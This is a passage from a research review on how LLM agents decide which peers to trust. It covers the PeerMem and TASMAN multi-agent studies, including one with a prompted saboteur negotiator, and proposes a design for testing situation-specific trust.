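In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) followed agents from the record to the choice of advisor to the final answer. Six copies of a language model answered HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two passages. Each agent received one passage. Two agents had the evidence and four had irrelevant passages, but none was told which kind it had. The agents gave a first answer and then went through three rounds. In each round, every agent chose an agent, possibly itself,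 read that agent's latest answer and revised its own. They shared only their answers, not their passages or reasoning.

MACE, the peer selector built by Choi and colleagues, chose which agents to consult. After each revision, it received a reward based on how good the new answer was and how much the answer had improved. The same two agents held the evidence for 40 questions, so MACE could learn whom to consult. PeerMem, the extension by Chu and colleagues, saves these records for later use. On 40 new questions with the same evidence holders, the researchers compared saved records with fresh ones, shuffled ones and random choice. They ran the experiment 12 times with each of two models.

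Regret here is the shortfall compared with always consulting the best peer. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Record | Regret, Qwen3-32B | Answer score, Qwen3-32B | Regret, Gemma-4-31B | Answer score, Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fresh | 53.3 | 34.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 |
| Saved | 49.4 | 33.6 | 25.5 | 15.1 |
| Shuffled | 53.3 | 33.6 | 26.7 | 14.4 |
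| Random choice | 73.5 | 31.6 | 32.4 | 13.8 |

Saved records cut regret by 7.4% on Qwen (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 12.8%) and by 6.0% on Gemma (0.5% to 11.5%). The share of choices that went to another agent with evidence rose by 4.9 percentage points on Qwen and 4.1 on Gemma. But there was no detectable gain in the final answers, whose score changed by −1.26 points on Qwen (−3.15 to +0.62) and by +0.23 on Gemma (−0.57 to +1.04).

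Regret was the gap between the chosen peer's average reward and the best peer's. Each average covered the rewards that followed from consulting that peer, pooled over all the conditions. Because regret did not depend on the reward the agent received when it consulted the chosen peer on a given occasion, it could fall without better answers. On Qwen, the average reward was slightly lower with saved records than with fresh ones, though the difference was within the margin of error.

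When Qwen agents with saved records consulted another agent, its answer was better than their own 20.9% of the time, compared with 18.7% for agents with fresh records. However, the agents with saved records were no more likely to adopt the other agent's answer when the two disagreed, and they improved no more per consultation.

The expected gain was also small. With fresh records, consulting an evidence holder improved a Qwen agent's answer by about 5 points more than consulting another agent did. If 4.9% of the choices shifted to evidence holders in each of three rounds, the final score would rise by at most about 0.75 points. The upper end of the measured interval is just below that figure, so either part of the benefit was lost or the 12 runs scored low by chance. The experiment would have needed about 120 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

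The study had no condition without advice, but the agents' first answers can serve as a baseline. With Qwen, first answers averaged about 28 points, and consulting others clearly raised the score. With Gemma, they averaged about 15.7, slightly more than the final answers under any of the four conditions. In one exchange, a Gemma agent correctly answered that Ferocactus and Silene are both plants, then changed its answer to "Insufficient information" after reading that from a peer. When consultation slightly lowers scores overall, choosing better advisors can do little more than reduce the loss.

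The shuffled records gave a partial check on whether the benefit depended on knowing which peer was which. On Qwen, regret was 7.4% lower with saved records than with shuffled ones, and the shuffled records were no better than fresh ones. On Gemma, the difference was inconclusive. The check was partial because about a third of the records learned about evidence holders still belonged to an evidence holder after the shuffle. Half of these did so because each agent kept its record of itself.

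### When the evidence moved

Records can also mislead if the advisors' roles change. Chu and colleagues tested this with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, again in 12 runs. After 40 questions of learning, they either left the evidence with the same agents or moved it to two that had held irrelevant passages. In each case, they compared saved records with fresh ones.

Saved records changed the final score by −0.11 points (−1.92 to +1.70) when roles stayed the same and by −1.50 points (−2.79 to −0.20) when roles changed. Concluding that saved records do harm only when roles change requires a test of the difference between these two effects, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main result. The difference was −1.38 points (−3.50 to +0.73). Because this interval includes zero, the results don't establish that the effect of saved records depends on whether roles change.

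The interval makes it unlikely that the change of roles made saved records more than 3.5 points worse, or more than 0.73 points better, relative to fresh ones. The change could still have made no difference, or made them 3 points worse, which would be a large loss for agents that score about 25. The interval applies only to these 40 test questions, because every run used the same ones.

Agents with outdated records chose themselves 5 percentage points more often than agents with fresh records did, so they were not simply going back to the former evidence holders. Moving the evidence also changed what each agent knew, so the test cannot separate misplaced trust in others from misplaced reliance on oneself.

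### Knowing whom to trust without reaching agreement

The record can be accurate and still make no difference to results. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TASMAN, a series of 20 negotiations among the same five language-model agents. In each negotiation, the agents had up to 15 rounds to agree on five issues, such as budget and location, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The four honest agents could always have passed a deal that suited them all.

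After each negotiation, every agent updated its trust scores for the others and carried only those scores into the next one. To set the scores, agents either counted good and bad behaviour for a Beta record, filled in a fixed scoring sheet or used their own criteria. Some agents received only the scores, while others also received instructions for using them when proposing and voting. Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both now old, and ran the series of negotiations ten times for each condition.

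By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, which had two hard bargainers among the honest agents, 82.5% to 100% of the agents' assessments gave the saboteur the lowest trust. Yet trust scores without instructions never clearly raised agreement above the level reached by agents with no trust scores. The next table shows Grok's results with a Beta record in a second setting, which had one hard bargainer.

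| What the honest agents received | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---:|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores only | 35.5% |
| Instructions, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Instructions, with random scores | 55.5% |
| Instructions, with the scores formed by agents without them | 66.0% |
| Instructions, with the agents' own scores | 68.5% |

Sarker and colleagues got the 66.0% by replaying the trust scores from the 35.5% condition to agents that had instructions. Agreement rose by 30.5 points. When agents with instructions formed their own scores, agreement rose by only another 2.5 points, which could be chance. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from how the agents used the scores.

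Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing trust, under any instructions, minus its actual rate. Nobody can try every instruction, so the replay gives only a lower bound on the gap. For Grok with a Beta record in this setting, that bound is about 30 points. In the main setting, the replay raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 points, and none of these gains was clearly above zero.

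The fixed and random scores test whether the instructions would have worked without useful trust. They raised agreement somewhat, but not clearly above the 45.5% for agents with no scores. When Grok agents used their own criteria, instructions also brought agreement to 68.5%, which was 13 points higher than with random scores, a statistically clear difference.

Gemini used its trust less effectively than Grok. In the main setting, using its own criteria, it identified the saboteur in about 98% of assessments, more often than Grok did, but none of the trust conditions clearly changed its agreement rate. In about 90% of its failed negotiations with trust, a hard bargainer had joined the saboteur in rejecting a proposal that every honest agent could have accepted. The hard bargainers usually knew who the saboteur was, but they recognised that its vote made their own decisive in only 0.8% of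 cases.

A higher agreement rate is not always an improvement. GPT-5.4-Mini, run without step-by-step reasoning, agreed in 99.5% of negotiations even without trust scores, but in 68% of those deals at least one agent got less than it would have with no deal. Sarker and colleagues therefore also measured how much the honest agents gained.

### A fair test of situation-specific trust

A test of situation-specific trust should begin with simulated advisors, because the designer then knows which advisor is best in each situation. The designer can also vary how specialised the advisors are, how much evidence the advisee has about each situation and how conditions change over time.

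The range of specialisation should include a case in which one advisor is best at everything, to show how much separate records hurt performance when they are unnecessary. Even when different advisors are best at different kinds of task, choosing between them by task may help little. Qiao compared two models on 200 coding problems. GPT-4o solved 91.2% of the easy problems and 38.0% of the hard ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 89.5% and 56.5%. Choosing the model by difficulty would have solved 75.9% of all the problems, compared with 75.0% for always using Claude. For real agents, Xia and Wang's test on past results can estimate this gain in advance, ideally with separate tasks for choosing the agents and scoring them.

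The test should vary the amount of evidence from no results per advisor and situation to a hundred or more. Separate records for each situation can do slightly worse than global trust when results are very scarce, and this would not show up in a test with plenty of evidence.

The test should include some untested advisors who are better than the familiar one and some who are worse. In one of Qiao's simulations, untested specialists succeeded 35% of the time and a familiar generalist 40%. Qiao's cautious rule always chose the generalist, so it was never wrong, while the same system without the penalty for uncertainty chose wrongly 13.6% of the time. If the specialists had succeeded 45% of the time, the cautious rule would have been wrong every time. Counting wrong choices also exaggerates the cautious rule's advantage, because each wrong choice lowered the chance of success by only 5 percentage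 points, or about 0.7 points averaged over all tasks.

Drift should include changes in both the mix of situations and the advisors themselves, because these affect the two kinds of trust differently. Suppose A and B have their usual success rates, and the advisee has learned the correct records for 80% light and 20% heavy traffic. The table shows the advisee's success rate before a change and immediately after, before it has learned anything new.

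| Condition | Global trust | Situation-specific trust |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before any change | 78% | 88% |
| Heavy traffic rises to 80% | 42% | 82% |
| A and B swap abilities | 64% | 54% |

Separate records protect the advisee when jams become more common, but harm it when the advisors swap abilities. The advisee may also recover slowly from the swap in heavy traffic, where new evidence arrives less often. The test should therefore report how many decisions the advisee needs to recover under each method, and include both gradual and sudden changes.

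For each combination of these conditions, the designer can first give all the methods the same history and check whether they rank the advisors correctly in each situation. Each method then chooses its own advisors on new tasks, while the designer records whom it consults and how well the agent does. The shuffled version should swap records between advisors within each situation, so that only the link between advisor and record changes. The designer should use separate practice runs to choose settings such as the rate of forgetting. When calculating confidence intervals, the designer should treat each complete run as one observation, as Chu and colleagues did, because decisions within a run depend on the same developing record.

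Evaluators should report results for each situation as well as on average, with the number of decisions in each situation. An average understates a large gain in an uncommon situation, such as a traffic jam, and can hide harm. If jams make up 20% of the traffic, a method that gains 5 points in light traffic and loses 10 in jams still gains 2 points overall.
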